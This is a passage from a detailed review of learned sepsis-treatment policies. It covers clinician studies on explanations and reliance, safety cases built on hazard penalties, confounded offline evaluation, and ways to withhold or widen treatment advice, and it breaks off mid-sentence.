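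However, predicting what doctors do is different from choosing what helps patients. A team can check a prediction against the recorded decision, but the record does not show what would have happened under another treatment. In the sepsis comparison, three of the four reinforcement-learning policies had higher estimated values than the policy based on the most common treatment. But random treatment scored higher still, so these estimates give a hospital no good reason to think that choosing the readable trees would lead to more deaths. They also don't establish that the trees would improve survival by about one percentage point over clinicians.

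## Do explanations help clinicians decide well?

Estimates of a policy's value assume that patients receive the treatment it recommends. In practice, a clinician reads the recommendation, perhaps with an explanation, and may prescribe something else. Several research teams have studied how clinicians respond to such recommendations, mostly with recorded or simulated patients.

### Liking, confidence, concordance and correct reliance

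These studies measure different outcomes that are easily confused. Clinicians may find a tool useful or feel more confident when they use it. They may choose what it recommends more often, which is called *concordance*. Or they may accept its good recommendations and reject its bad ones, which is correct reliance. Only correct reliance is a direct reason to expect better care.

Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, 80 good and 20 bad. One doctor follows 70 of the good ones and 10 of the bad ones. Another follows 78 of the good ones and 2 of the bad ones. Both have a concordance of 80%, but the first decides correctly 80 times (70 acceptances and 10 rejections) and the second 96 times (78 acceptances and 18 rejections).

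Many developers hope that explanations will make the first doctor decide like the second. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* makes the case that written explanations can help physicians understand and verify the reasoning behind a suggested diagnosis. On this view, explanations build warranted trust, so doctors accept more good advice and less bad advice. The opposing view is that explanations persuade people regardless of quality, so the first doctor might follow 78 good recommendations and 18 bad ones. Concordance would rise from 80% to 96%, but the doctor would still make the right call only 80 times.

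To tell these views apart, researchers need to know which recommendations are good. They can check this for many diagnoses but usually not for sepsis treatment. If a patient receives fluid and dies, nobody knows whether a vasopressor would have saved them. Expert review doesn't fully solve this, because a policy is most valuable where it improves on expert practice, and experts may mistake those improvements for errors. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which a system may give better advice than doctors on average but sometimes be wrong, and its users lack the context to tell when.

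### Four patients and four displays

Sivaraman and colleagues tested their rebuilt AI Clinician with 24 intensive-care clinicians from one American academic hospital system. Fifteen were attending physicians, three were fellows, and six were advanced practice providers, who also make sepsis treatment decisions. Each clinician reviewed the cases of four real patients from MIMIC-IV on a video call while thinking aloud. They made separate choices for fluids and vasopressors, deciding whether to start or increase each, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged.

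The patients came in random order, but the displays always came in this order:

1. No recommendation.
2. A recommendation in text, with doses.
3. The text and the SHAP chart that explains the patient's cluster.
4. The text and a bar chart of five treatments ranked by estimated value, with colours showing how often clinicians had chosen each one for similar patients.

The team picked moments when the AI Clinician recommended one strategy and clinicians in the data had most often chosen another. One patient was a 76-year-old woman on a ventilator with low blood pressure. The AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor and no change in fluid, while most attending physicians who saw no recommendation chose more fluid and no change in vasopressor. But the disagreement was smaller than the selection suggests, because for two of the four patients, most attending physicians who decided without the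 AI chose the same strategy as the AI.

The clearest differences in the ratings, on seven-point scales, were these:

| Rating | Comparison | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the AI | SHAP chart against text only | +0.83 (0.24 to 1.43) |
| AI's effect on the clinician's confidence | SHAP chart against text only | +1.08 (0.51 to 1.66) |
| Difficulty of the case | Treatment chart against no AI | +1.08 (0.46 to 1.71) |

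Clinicians said the explained AI made them more confident, but their confidence ratings for each decision did not differ significantly between displays. The cases also seemed harder to them when the screen showed more information. Because the displays came in a fixed order, some of these differences may reflect growing familiarity with the tool rather than the explanations.

Concordance hardly changed. Clinicians chose the AI's full recommendation about 42% of the time under each of the three AI displays and 33% of the time when they had not seen it. Each figure is based on 24 decisions, so the difference is about ten decisions versus eight. A 95% confidence interval for ten out of 24 is roughly 22% to 61%, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

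Seeing the AI may still have changed what clinicians did. Their agreement with the attending physicians' majority choice fell from 63% without the AI to 50% with it, although the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that departed from the majority choice, only six fully matched the AI's recommendation. In the other 30, clinicians followed neither, and the transcripts help explain why.

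### Ignoring, negotiating, considering and relying

Sivaraman and colleagues grouped the clinicians by how they used the recommendations:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Use of the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Never influenced the decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted, changed or delayed separate parts |
| Consider | 3 | Either followed the recommendation or overrode it |
| Rely | 2 | Always accepted at least part |

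The seven clinicians who ignored the AI usually had a firm view of the patient already. Some still lost confidence when its recommendation differed from theirs. One clinician, who would normally have given fluid without hesitation, said the tool had made them think more about vasopressors.

Clinicians who negotiated made 36 decisions with the AI. It had no influence on 18 of them, and in 14 the clinicians agreed with its advice on one of the two treatments but not the other. Some accepted the plan but not its timing. One attending physician would have started with fluid and added the recommended vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. These clinicians were more willing to accept unexpected advice for stable patients than for those who seemed to be deteriorating. They rated the AI's usefulness at 4.6 on average, compared with 2.8 for everyone else.

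The three who considered the AI followed it in three of their nine decisions, mainly when they were unsure. Seniority did not seem to explain the patterns, since both clinicians who relied on the AI were attending physicians. Groups this small provide little evidence of how common each pattern would be elsewhere.

Many objections were about information the AI did not have. Eleven clinicians wanted to examine the patient further, for example by raising the legs or using ultrasound to find out whether more fluid would help. Other objections were about the form of the advice. The third fluid level was only 75 mL over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Several clinicians also would not commit to four hours of a risky treatment without checking its effect sooner.

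Eight clinicians expected the AI to follow the guidelines, which put fluid before vasopressors. Some wanted it to match their own practice, and one said a tool that agreed with his decisions 95% of the time could be convincing. Such a tool might save him work, but it could improve at most 5% of his decisions. Several said they would judge the tool by its published evidence before using it, and some asked for a randomised trial. Explaining a single recommendation can't provide that kind of evidence.

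One clinician rejected a recommendation because the SHAP chart didn't show why low blood urea nitrogen should lead to fluid rather than a vasopressor. It was reasonable to want that explanation, but the chart explained only the clustering. Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the chart less useful. The clinician's decision may have been right, but it was based on a misunderstanding that the display made easy.

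The treatment chart came closer to showing evidence, and one clinician found its comparison of outcomes the most convincing reason to change a decision. But another dropped a plan to restart vasopressors partly because few clinicians in the data had done so. Three clinicians were suspicious of the figures on what others had done, which could steer novices towards common mistakes. So a display meant to explain a policy that departs from common practice can also push doctors back towards common practice.

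### Half a recommendation is a different treatment

Accepting the vasopressor and declining the fluid may look like a cautious compromise. But the AI Clinician estimates the value of each combination of doses, and the two treatments can affect each other. Suppose the estimated chances of survival for one patient are:

| | No vasopressor | Low-dose vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| No fluid | 74% | 68% |
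| 500 mL of fluid | 76% | 81% |

The policy recommends both treatments, but a clinician may accept only the vasopressor. By the policy's own estimates, that is the worst of the four options, worse than giving neither treatment.

The table in this example contains a value for the compromise, but in the real tool that cell may be empty because rarely used treatments have no estimate. Every Q-value is also calculated as if the policy will make all later decisions, but a clinician who changes one recommendation will probably change others. The 25 combinations also don't include a plan to give fluid now and a vasopressor in two hours.

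The policy's overall estimated value has the same gap. Importance sampling gives no weight to patients who received only half of a recommended combination, so the estimate contains no information about them. If clinicians accepted only half of a recommendation in 10% of decisions, only about 23% of patients (0.9¹⁴) would go through a stay of 14 four-hour blocks without a partly accepted recommendation. In the group that negotiated, the rate of partial acceptance was 14 out of 36 (39%), though the team had chosen cases that made disagreement likely.

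Sivaraman and colleagues think negotiating comes closest to appropriate reliance, because the clinicians who negotiated considered several options and could correct for facts that the data omit. But a hospital that introduced the AI Clinician would in effect be using the policy as changed by its doctors, and nobody has estimated the value of that combination. The team suggests that a future tool could compare starting both treatments at once with starting one after the other, a choice that clinicians already make.

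### Does the explanation add anything to the dose?

A larger experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, measured exact doses instead of broad choices. Eighty-six intensive-care doctors prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour for 16 patients each. The first four were practice cases. For the other 12, each doctor experienced all four of the following conditions with different patients:

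- patient data only;
- the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients;
- the AI Clinician's suggested doses;
- the suggested doses with an explanation.

Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the team could measure how far each kind of information moved the dose for that patient:

| Information added | Average change in fluid (mL per hour) | Average change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
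|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes were statistically significant for the AI, with or without an explanation, but not for other doctors' doses. The changes are absolute differences, which count a change in either direction as positive, so ordinary variation between doctors can make them larger. They also do not show that anyone's dose improved. The relevant comparison is between the last two rows, where the explanation made almost no difference.

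Part of the reason may be the type of explanation, which listed the five variables on which the patient was closest to the assigned cluster's average. If a patient had typical sodium and potassium for the cluster but blood pressure 1.5 standard deviations below the cluster's average, the list might include sodium and potassium and leave out blood pressure, which a doctor would probably want to know about first. Several participants said the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible. The result is therefore evidence about a weak explanation, and a better one might have had more effect.

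On a scale from 1 to 5, doctors in training rated the usefulness of the explanations at 2.22, and senior doctors rated it at 1.97. These ratings did not predict how closely a doctor followed the explained advice, so a team that relied on a satisfaction survey could misjudge the tool's influence.

Recommendations also made doctors' prescriptions more alike when the suggested dose was lower than their usual dose, and more varied when it was higher. One plausible reason is that some doctors accepted the higher dose and others did not. A hospital using such a tool to standardise care could therefore make it less consistent for some patients.

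The experiment does not support the idea that explanations are especially persuasive to experienced doctors. It also can't show whether explanations build warranted trust, because nobody knew which doses were best.

### Dangerous advice in a simulated ward

The same research group then tested how doctors respond to advice that most would recognise as unsafe. Festor and colleagues placed 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis. After prescribing doses, they saw an AI recommendation with four explanations and could revise their prescription. They also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

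The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme under- or overdoses. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient who already had high blood pressure and leaking, infected heart valves. In a pilot of the cases, doctors agreed with 93% of the safety labels. This method tests reliance without requiring anyone to know the best dose, because doctors can often agree that a dose is dangerous. But it provides little evidence about how doctors respond to advice that is only slightly worse than the alternative.

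Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% rejection rate for unsafe advice in the paper's abstract also counts cases in which the physician asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose. About 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead if the physician had been working alone, and in about six of those the physician did not ask for help. Stopping a safe dose is not always an error, because a physician may reasonably prefer a different one.

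Rejecting the advice did not always mean escaping its influence. After unsafe recommendations, vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kg per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe ones. Festor and colleagues measured influence as the share of the distance to the advice that the physician moved:

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{final dose} - \text{initial dose}}{\text{advised dose} - \text{initial dose}}$$

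Suppose a physician first prescribes 0.10, sees unsafe advice to give 0.60, and settles on 0.18. The dose has moved 0.08 of the 0.50 toward the advice, so the influence is 16%. The physician would probably have stopped the advised dose, but still almost doubled the original prescription. On this measure, influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice.

In Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, the team examined where 19 of these physicians looked. They wore glasses that recorded each *fixation*, a moment when the eyes rest on one place. The four explanations described:

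- how much better the recommended treatment's Q-value was than the others;
- the predicted change in short-term mortality;
- the five most important inputs;
- the three past cases that had most influenced the policy's learning.

Doctors looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe advice. They also looked at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 94 fixations compared with 75, but this difference was not statistically significant. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small to settle the question, and conclude that the explanations did not clearly protect doctors from bad advice.

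That conclusion is reasonable, but the explanations had little chance to help. Each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so even careful readers could not have found a flaw in them that appeared only in the unsafe version. The experiment is better evidence of whether doctors turn to explanations when advice looks wrong than of whether an accurate explanation would help them.

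The past cases came closest to showing the evidence behind a recommendation, but physicians rated them the least useful of the four explanations, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. The average for explanations overall was 3.2. Physicians gave the past cases the most attention relative to their space on the screen, but this does not mean that physicians valued them, because longer text takes longer to read. For all four explanations, the time physicians spent looking predicted their usefulness ratings poorly.

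### Antidepressants with right and wrong advice

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Five specialists had scored 24 drugs for each patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice. Accuracy in this study therefore means agreement with the specialists' scores, not recovery from depression.

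Each clinician made five choices without advice and 12 with it. The researchers supplied the advice, making it right in eight cases and wrong in four. They presented it either alone or with a list of influential features of the patient's history, a set of prescribing rules, or a placebo explanation. The placebo stated only that the recommendations were based on the patient's diagnosis codes, to test whether any explanation, even an uninformative one, makes advice more persuasive.

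Without advice, clinicians scored an average of 0.357. With advice they scored:

| Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Influential features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians' average score with advice was 0.356, almost exactly what they had scored alone. Wrong advice lowered the average to 0.299, a small effect of 0.16 standard deviations, and right advice raised it to 0.384, which was not a statistically significant gain. The simulated system would have scored 0.667 by itself, so clinicians did not follow it most of the time. Even if every recommendation had been right, their average would have been only about 0.384.

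Clinicians scored lowest, at 0.262, when wrong advice came with influential features. This was 0.28 standard deviations below their score without advice. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations do not protect clinicians from bad advice and can worsen overreliance. The first conclusion has better support than the second. Clinicians scored 0.298 with wrong advice alone, but the confidence intervals overlap widely (0.214 to 0.310 with features and 0.250 to 0.345 without), and the team reports no significant difference between the explanation types. The placebo explanation also provided no evidence that the mere presence of an explanation persuades clinicians.

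Clinicians made worse choices after wrong advice but were about as confident in them, averaging 3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.65 after correct advice and 3.67 without advice. They rated wrong advice slightly less helpful than correct advice (3.40 against 3.52), so they may have noticed some of the errors.

### Skin images and the effect of expertise

The strongest evidence that explanations can persuade regardless of quality comes from a 2026 Nature Medicine paper on diagnosing skin conditions, titled, according to TechFeed, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. It applies only indirectly to treatment policies, because the diagnoses had known answers and participants could look at the images themselves. In one experiment, 623 lay people tried to tell melanoma from harmless moles, and in another, 153 primary care physicians distinguished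 between four conditions, including Lyme disease and a skin lymphoma. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw an explanation, such as text from a language model.

Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that a correct prediction with a written explanation raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the prediction alone did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanation and 14.6% without it. The persuasion view predicts this pattern. If these figures are percentage points, an explained AI would have to be right more than about 61% of the time (21.1/34.5) for lay people to benefit on average. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

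Physicians' accuracy, by contrast, improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and 17.7% with a written explanation. Digital Health Insights notes that the difference between these gains was not statistically significant, though TechFeed describes the explanations as harmful to physicians. The explanations did make physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right, which can help them recognize when to seek a second opinion. This gives some support to the warranted-trust view.

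Reports of the study differ on how well medical training protects against bad advice. MIT IMES says that incorrect assistance did not mislead clinicians, while Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* says that the persuasive effect weakens sharply with training but does not disappear. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* cites an older study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

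Expertise may help most when a doctor can check an explanation independently. If the explanation is that a skin lesion has an irregular border, a physician can look at the lesion. But if it is that creatinine and heart rate put a patient in a certain cluster, an intensive-care doctor can confirm both measurements and still have no way to judge whether the recommended vasopressor is better than fluid. Physicians' resistance to bad explanations of skin images may therefore not extend to sepsis treatment.

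### Warranted trust or persuasion?

Some evidence favours explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In one of them, explanations helped clinicians agree with correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. However, three of the 11 found over-reliance or related biases, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. The review covers many kinds of medical AI, so its positive results do not show that explanations of a sepsis policy would have the same effect.

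The quality of an explanation may not affect how much it influences people. In an experiment with non-clinicians that Nagendran and colleagues describe, advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, but good and poor explanations had about the same effect. People may have treated the presence of an explanation as a sign that the advice was sound. The studies of clinicians choosing treatments found no clear effect of this kind, perhaps because the doctors had their own views or the explanations were unconvincing.

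For treatment decisions, neither view has strong support. The sepsis studies show that clinicians can value an explanation without following the advice more often, and that doses can shift as much without an explanation as with one. The antidepressant study, which could mark advice as right or wrong, found no type of explanation that clearly improved decisions. High ratings, including the physicians' ratings of Delphi, are therefore weak grounds for adopting an explained policy.

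How a hospital presents the advice may matter as much as what the explanation contains. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people in the skin study relied on the AI more when they saw explanations before forming their own view, and suggests asking users to commit to an initial judgement first. The physicians in the simulated ward did this and still changed their prescriptions in 46% of cases after seeing the AI's advice.

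## What must be shown before such a policy is used on patients?

Explanations have not clearly helped doctors tell good treatment advice from bad, so a hospital considering a learned policy needs other grounds for using it. Researchers disagree less than it seems about what those grounds should be. Some would insist on a policy that people can read, others would rely on rigorous testing, and others would require stronger evidence the more control the system has over care.

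### Readable models, validation or rising evidence

Rudin argued for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). An explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and readers can't tell which. If a readable model performs as well, as Rudin expects with data like these, the black box adds risk without benefit.

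Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam also distrust post-hoc explanations, but they recommend thorough validation in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They think explanation methods can help developers look for faults in a system, but can't assure a doctor that a single decision is right. Medicine has a precedent for relying on validation, since doctors prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that they work, even though nobody fully understands how.

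Zhao arranges the evidence for a policy in six steps, each of which depends on the ones before it. For a sepsis policy, they might look like this:

| Step | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Formulation | Is survival the right goal, and is four hours the right interval? |
| Identification | Did enough similar patients receive the recommended dose? |
| Estimation | Do several methods of evaluation agree that patients would do better? |
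| Stress testing | Does the advantage survive a different reward or a different hospital? |
| Prospective study | Do patients do better when doctors use the system? |
| Monitoring | Is this still true two years later? |

Zhao argues that the evidence required should rise with how immediate and irreversible the system's actions are. A policy that only gives researchers ideas for trials could stop at the third or fourth step, while one that controls an infusion pump could not.

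None of these authors would approve a policy just because its explanations sound plausible. They would probably all accept a neural policy that had lowered mortality in a large randomised trial, though Rudin would ask whether a readable policy could do as well. If none could, her argument would give little reason to withhold the neural one.

The dispute is therefore mainly about policies that have not been through a trial, as most in this field have not. Past cases can validate a diagnostic tool, but validating a treatment policy properly means testing it on new patients, because the records don't show how another dose would have worked. Before such a test, somebody has to decide whether the policy is safe enough to try. Readability is most useful here, because a doctor who finds "no treatment" listed for the most severe cases can object before anyone is harmed. But it can't establish benefit,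 as the zero-drug policy shows.

### A safety case for the AI Clinician

Engineers who build hazardous systems often have to write a safety case. They list what could go wrong, turn each hazard into a requirement, and collect evidence that the system meets it. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. The team, which included some of the AI Clinician's developers, followed AMLAS, a method for linking hazards in the whole system to requirements for its machine-learning parts.

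With no agreed standard for sepsis doses, the team used expert opinion and published research to define four decisions that are dangerous in most circumstances. They then counted how often clinicians had made these decisions, using 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III:

| Hazard | Data points at risk | Clinicians made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor, despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
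| Maximum vasopressor despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid, despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37.4% |

For three of the hazards, the AI Clinician recommended the dangerous option less often than clinicians chose it. The difference was not statistically significant for the third hazard in the table. The test probably overstates the certainty because it treated data points as independent, although many come from the same patient.

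The team then changed the reward. They subtracted 30 points whenever a clinician in the training data had made one of the four decisions, a figure they reached by trial and error, and retrained the policy. Across all four hazards, the totals were:

| | Hazardous decisions |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 |

The retrained policy made 12% fewer hazardous decisions than clinicians but only 6% fewer than the original policy, and it still made thousands of dangerous recommendations. If it kept the AI Clinician's clusters, part of the reason may be that it recommends a single treatment for all the blocks in a row. If a row contains 260 blocks and three of them have very low blood pressure, a 30-point penalty in those three lowers the row's average value of withholding treatment by only about 0.35 points (3 × 30/260). This would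 rarely change the row's recommendation, so the three patients would still go untreated.

Zhao warns against this approach in general. If a penalty is the only thing that prevents a dangerous action, the algorithm can still choose that action when a larger expected reward elsewhere outweighs the penalty. A fixed rule that checks the patient's real blood pressure and blocks the recommendation would remove the hazard as defined. But such a rule needs a firm threshold, and Festor and colleagues point out that no clear one exists for low or high blood pressure. For example, some patients with brain injuries need high pressure.

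They also report that making the policy safer reduced its performance only slightly. Its estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for clinicians. Part of the fall reflects the new penalties. These values are hard to believe. If survival scores 100, as in the original AI Clinician, a value of 99.5 means that almost every patient would survive. An estimate that optimistic can't show whether the change made care slightly worse.

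Most of this work did not require anyone to understand the policy, since a team can count dangerous recommendations from a network as easily as from a table. Inspection mattered at other points, such as when the team compared how often each version recommended the 25 treatments. They found that the retrained policy recommended low-dose vasopressor more often, possibly to correct low blood pressure that would have gone untreated.

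They also used SHAP to identify the patients for whom clinicians made the dangerous decisions. Those left untreated with very low blood pressure tended to have low SOFA scores and low lactate, so clinicians may have deliberately tolerated the low pressure because these patients were otherwise fairly well. If so, some of the 53.7% were reasonable choices, and a policy that avoids them all is not necessarily safer.

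The four hazards each concern a single moment, so a policy could avoid all of them and still swing from no vasopressor to a high dose and back within 12 hours. An earlier paper by Jia and colleagues, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2020), identified abrupt changes in vasopressor dose as a hazard. Counting can only find hazards that someone has already thought of, and reading a policy or following its predictions for a patient is one way to think of more. In the roll-outs, for example, patients were sent home while still on vasopressors, a fault that nobody would have put on a list.

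### How a gain in the records can disappear

Hazard counts do not measure benefit, and estimates of benefit from past records are fragile. *Position* (2024) describes more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data, which showed that an algorithm's apparent performance can vary significantly with the evaluation method and the definition of the decision problem. Under some combinations of evaluation and reward, random treatment scored higher than the learned policies.

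*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how a policy's apparent benefit can vanish, using data from 44,894 stroke patients at 20 South Korean hospitals. The policies chose among six drug combinations, mainly of statins and drugs that prevent clots, once in the acute phase and again at discharge. The reward was based on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), and one point on the scale equals about 0.167 in the reward.

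Rhee evaluated the policies with fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates the Q-values of a fixed policy. Importance sampling was unusable because its effective sample size was 0.21% of the number of patients. The learned policy seemed to do slightly better than doctors, and more clearly so after Rhee added a penalty for early deterioration. A reader could have taken the result's p-value of 0.0002 as strong evidence.

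But patients with severe strokes usually have worse outcomes whatever the treatment. To remove this effect, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from information available before treatment, then rewarded only the difference from that prediction:

$$r = -\frac{\text{actual score} - \text{predicted score}}{6}$$

Suppose one patient has a mild stroke, a predicted score of 1 and an actual score of 1. Another has a severe stroke, a predicted score of 4 and an actual score of 3. The first patient did better on the raw scale, but after the correction the first earns 0 and the second earns 1/6, because only the second did better than predicted.

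| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Score at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Both parts corrected for predicted outcome | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Score at one year | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| Score at one year, corrected | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

In theory, the correction should not affect the comparison. Both policies are evaluated on the same patients, and the predicted score is fixed before treatment, so subtracting it changes both totals equally. The gain disappeared because the estimate depended on the predicted score, which should have cancelled out. Rhee attributes this to the evaluation counting the link between severity and outcome as an effect of treatment, and calls the problem reward-embedded confounding.

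The effect of the correction is easier to isolate at one year, because the corrected and uncorrected final rewards differ only in what Rhee subtracted from the patient's score. At three months, the corrected reward also dropped the uncorrected reward's extra terms for death and good recovery.

The E-value, a common safeguard, would not have revealed the problem, because it concerns only unrecorded factors and severity at admission was recorded. Rhee's most significant result had an approximate E-value of 18.37, which looks very reassuring compared with 1.46 for the vasopressin policy in OVISS.

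Even the uncorrected gain of 0.0101 was about 6% of one point on the disability scale, so it would have meant little to patients. Doctors in these hospitals already followed guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement, and 98.3% of the measurements did not change between the two decisions. The correction may also remove up to 27% of a real effect. The study therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from sepsis policies. Other teams could run its simple test on their own data.

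Rhee lists this test among six checks for such studies. Another is that the effective sample size should be at least 10% of the number of patients. Among the readable sepsis policies built from clinicians' most common treatments, those that allowed two or three treatments meet this threshold, but the one that always gave the most common treatment does not.

### Deaths that look like a treatment effect

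The records can also be misleading about why doctors stopped a treatment. According to *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026), doctors often withdraw vasopressors because a patient is moving to comfort care, not because the patient has recovered. Across studies, doctors had withdrawn life-sustaining treatment from between 0% and 84% of the patients who died in intensive care. The data usually don't label this decision.

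A policy trained to copy doctors could therefore learn to stop vasopressors in dying patients who still want full treatment. It would also score well on a standard test, which measures how closely it matches the recorded doses. If doctors stopped vasopressors in 100 very ill patients, 80 of whom were moving to comfort care, a policy that recommended stopping for all 100 would match the record perfectly, but the same recommendation would be wrong for any later patient who wanted treatment to continue and still needed the drug.

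A readable policy would help here, because a doctor would notice a rule that stops vasopressors when lactate is very high, but it would not supply the missing information. The AI Clinician's developers used a more direct remedy: they excluded patients from whom doctors had withdrawn treatment. How well this works depends on how well a team can identify those patients.

### Moving a policy to another setting

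A policy that passes every test at one hospital may fail at another. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, warns that reinforcement-learning results may not hold in other settings or as practice changes. The MIMIC-III records, for example, end in 2012, so a policy learned from them may not suit current practice.

Zhao explains why this is harder for a policy than for a risk score. A risk score has to stay accurate for the patients a new hospital already has, but a policy also changes what happens to those patients, so it has to be right about conditions that its own advice creates. If it recommends much less fluid than usual, then 12 hours later its patients will have had far less fluid than almost anyone in the training data. The further a policy departs from ordinary practice, the less its past performance shows about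 how well it will handle such conditions.

Suppose a hospital wanted to use a policy developed for intensive care in its emergency department. Many laboratory results would not be back when doctors made their first decisions. If the software filled the gaps with average values, every missing variable would have a standardised value of 0, and a very sick patient could be assigned to a cluster of moderately ill ones. The table would be as readable as before, with the same counts and outcomes in each row, but the row used for this patient would describe people who were less ill.

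Zhao wants teams to test a policy on different hospitals, time periods, staffing levels and treatment protocols, and to state under which conditions it stops being acceptable. Testing on a random split of one hospital's records does not show how these differences affect the policy.

### Giving advice less often

A policy does less harm if it withholds advice that is poorly founded. Zhao argues that the system should act on its uncertainty, for example by withholding a recommendation, requesting another measurement or referring the case to a senior doctor.

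A simple rule is to give advice only where the data offer enough support. The AI Clinician, for example, could withhold a recommendation unless clinicians gave that treatment more than 5% of the time in that row of the table. This would remove the advice from almost a third of the rows. It would also have prevented the recommendation to give fluid and a vasopressor to the woman recovering from heart surgery, since clinicians had hardly ever chosen that treatment for patients in her state. The rule is easy to apply to a table because the counts are already there. For a network, a team first has to decide which past patients are similar enough to include.

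A policy can also make no recommendation where the choice hardly matters. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (2025) applies a method called PROP-RL to loop diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid through the kidneys. The patients had come through the emergency department and needed extra oxygen. Each day, the policy recommended whether to give a diuretic.

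The team trained the policy on 29,765 hospital stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 stays from 2019. A neural network compressed 243 features of each patient's day, and a clustering algorithm then sorted the results into 60 states. The team chose the number of states by trying several sizes on ten different splits of the data and keeping settings that did well across them, so that the choice would not depend on one lucky split.

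Their algorithm avoided treatments that doctors rarely gave and lowered the value of poorly supported ones. It then marked a state as "unimportant" if no choice there had much effect on the estimated outcome:

| Policy's behaviour | States |
|---|---|
| Leaves the decision to doctors | 36 |
| Recommends what most doctors did | 22 |
| Departs clearly from usual practice | 2 |

A doctor reviewing the policy can start with two of the 60 states. For stays that included one of them, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, a difference of 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.7). If this effect were real, it would mean about one fewer death per 63 such stays.

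Leaving decisions to doctors also makes evaluation easier, as it did for the hypotension policies that advised only at decision points. But the estimate still depends on records from one hospital. The 36 states may look unimportant partly because the data are too noisy to reveal a difference, so the lack of advice in those states is not evidence that either choice is safe.

### Offering several treatments

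A system can offer every treatment that is nearly as good as the best one, rather than making no recommendation. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) calls this a set-valued policy. It lets a doctor use information that the reward leaves out, such as side effects or a patient's wishes.

For the patient described at the beginning, a level-1 dose of fluid with a level-1 vasopressor had an estimated value of 81, fluid alone 78 and no treatment 71. With a margin of 5%, the system offers every treatment with an estimated value of at least 0.95 × 81, or about 77, so the doctor can choose fluid alone or the combination. With a margin of 3%, the threshold rises to about 78.6 and the system offers only the combination.

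This calculation is flawed because the value of 78 assumes the best choice at every later step. If the doctor instead takes the worst permitted option each time, the losses compound. A 5% loss at each of 14 decisions could reduce an 81% chance of survival to about 40% (81 × 0.95¹⁴).

Tang and colleagues avoid this by calculating Q-values on the assumption that the doctor will always pick the worst treatment on offer. The system then offers:

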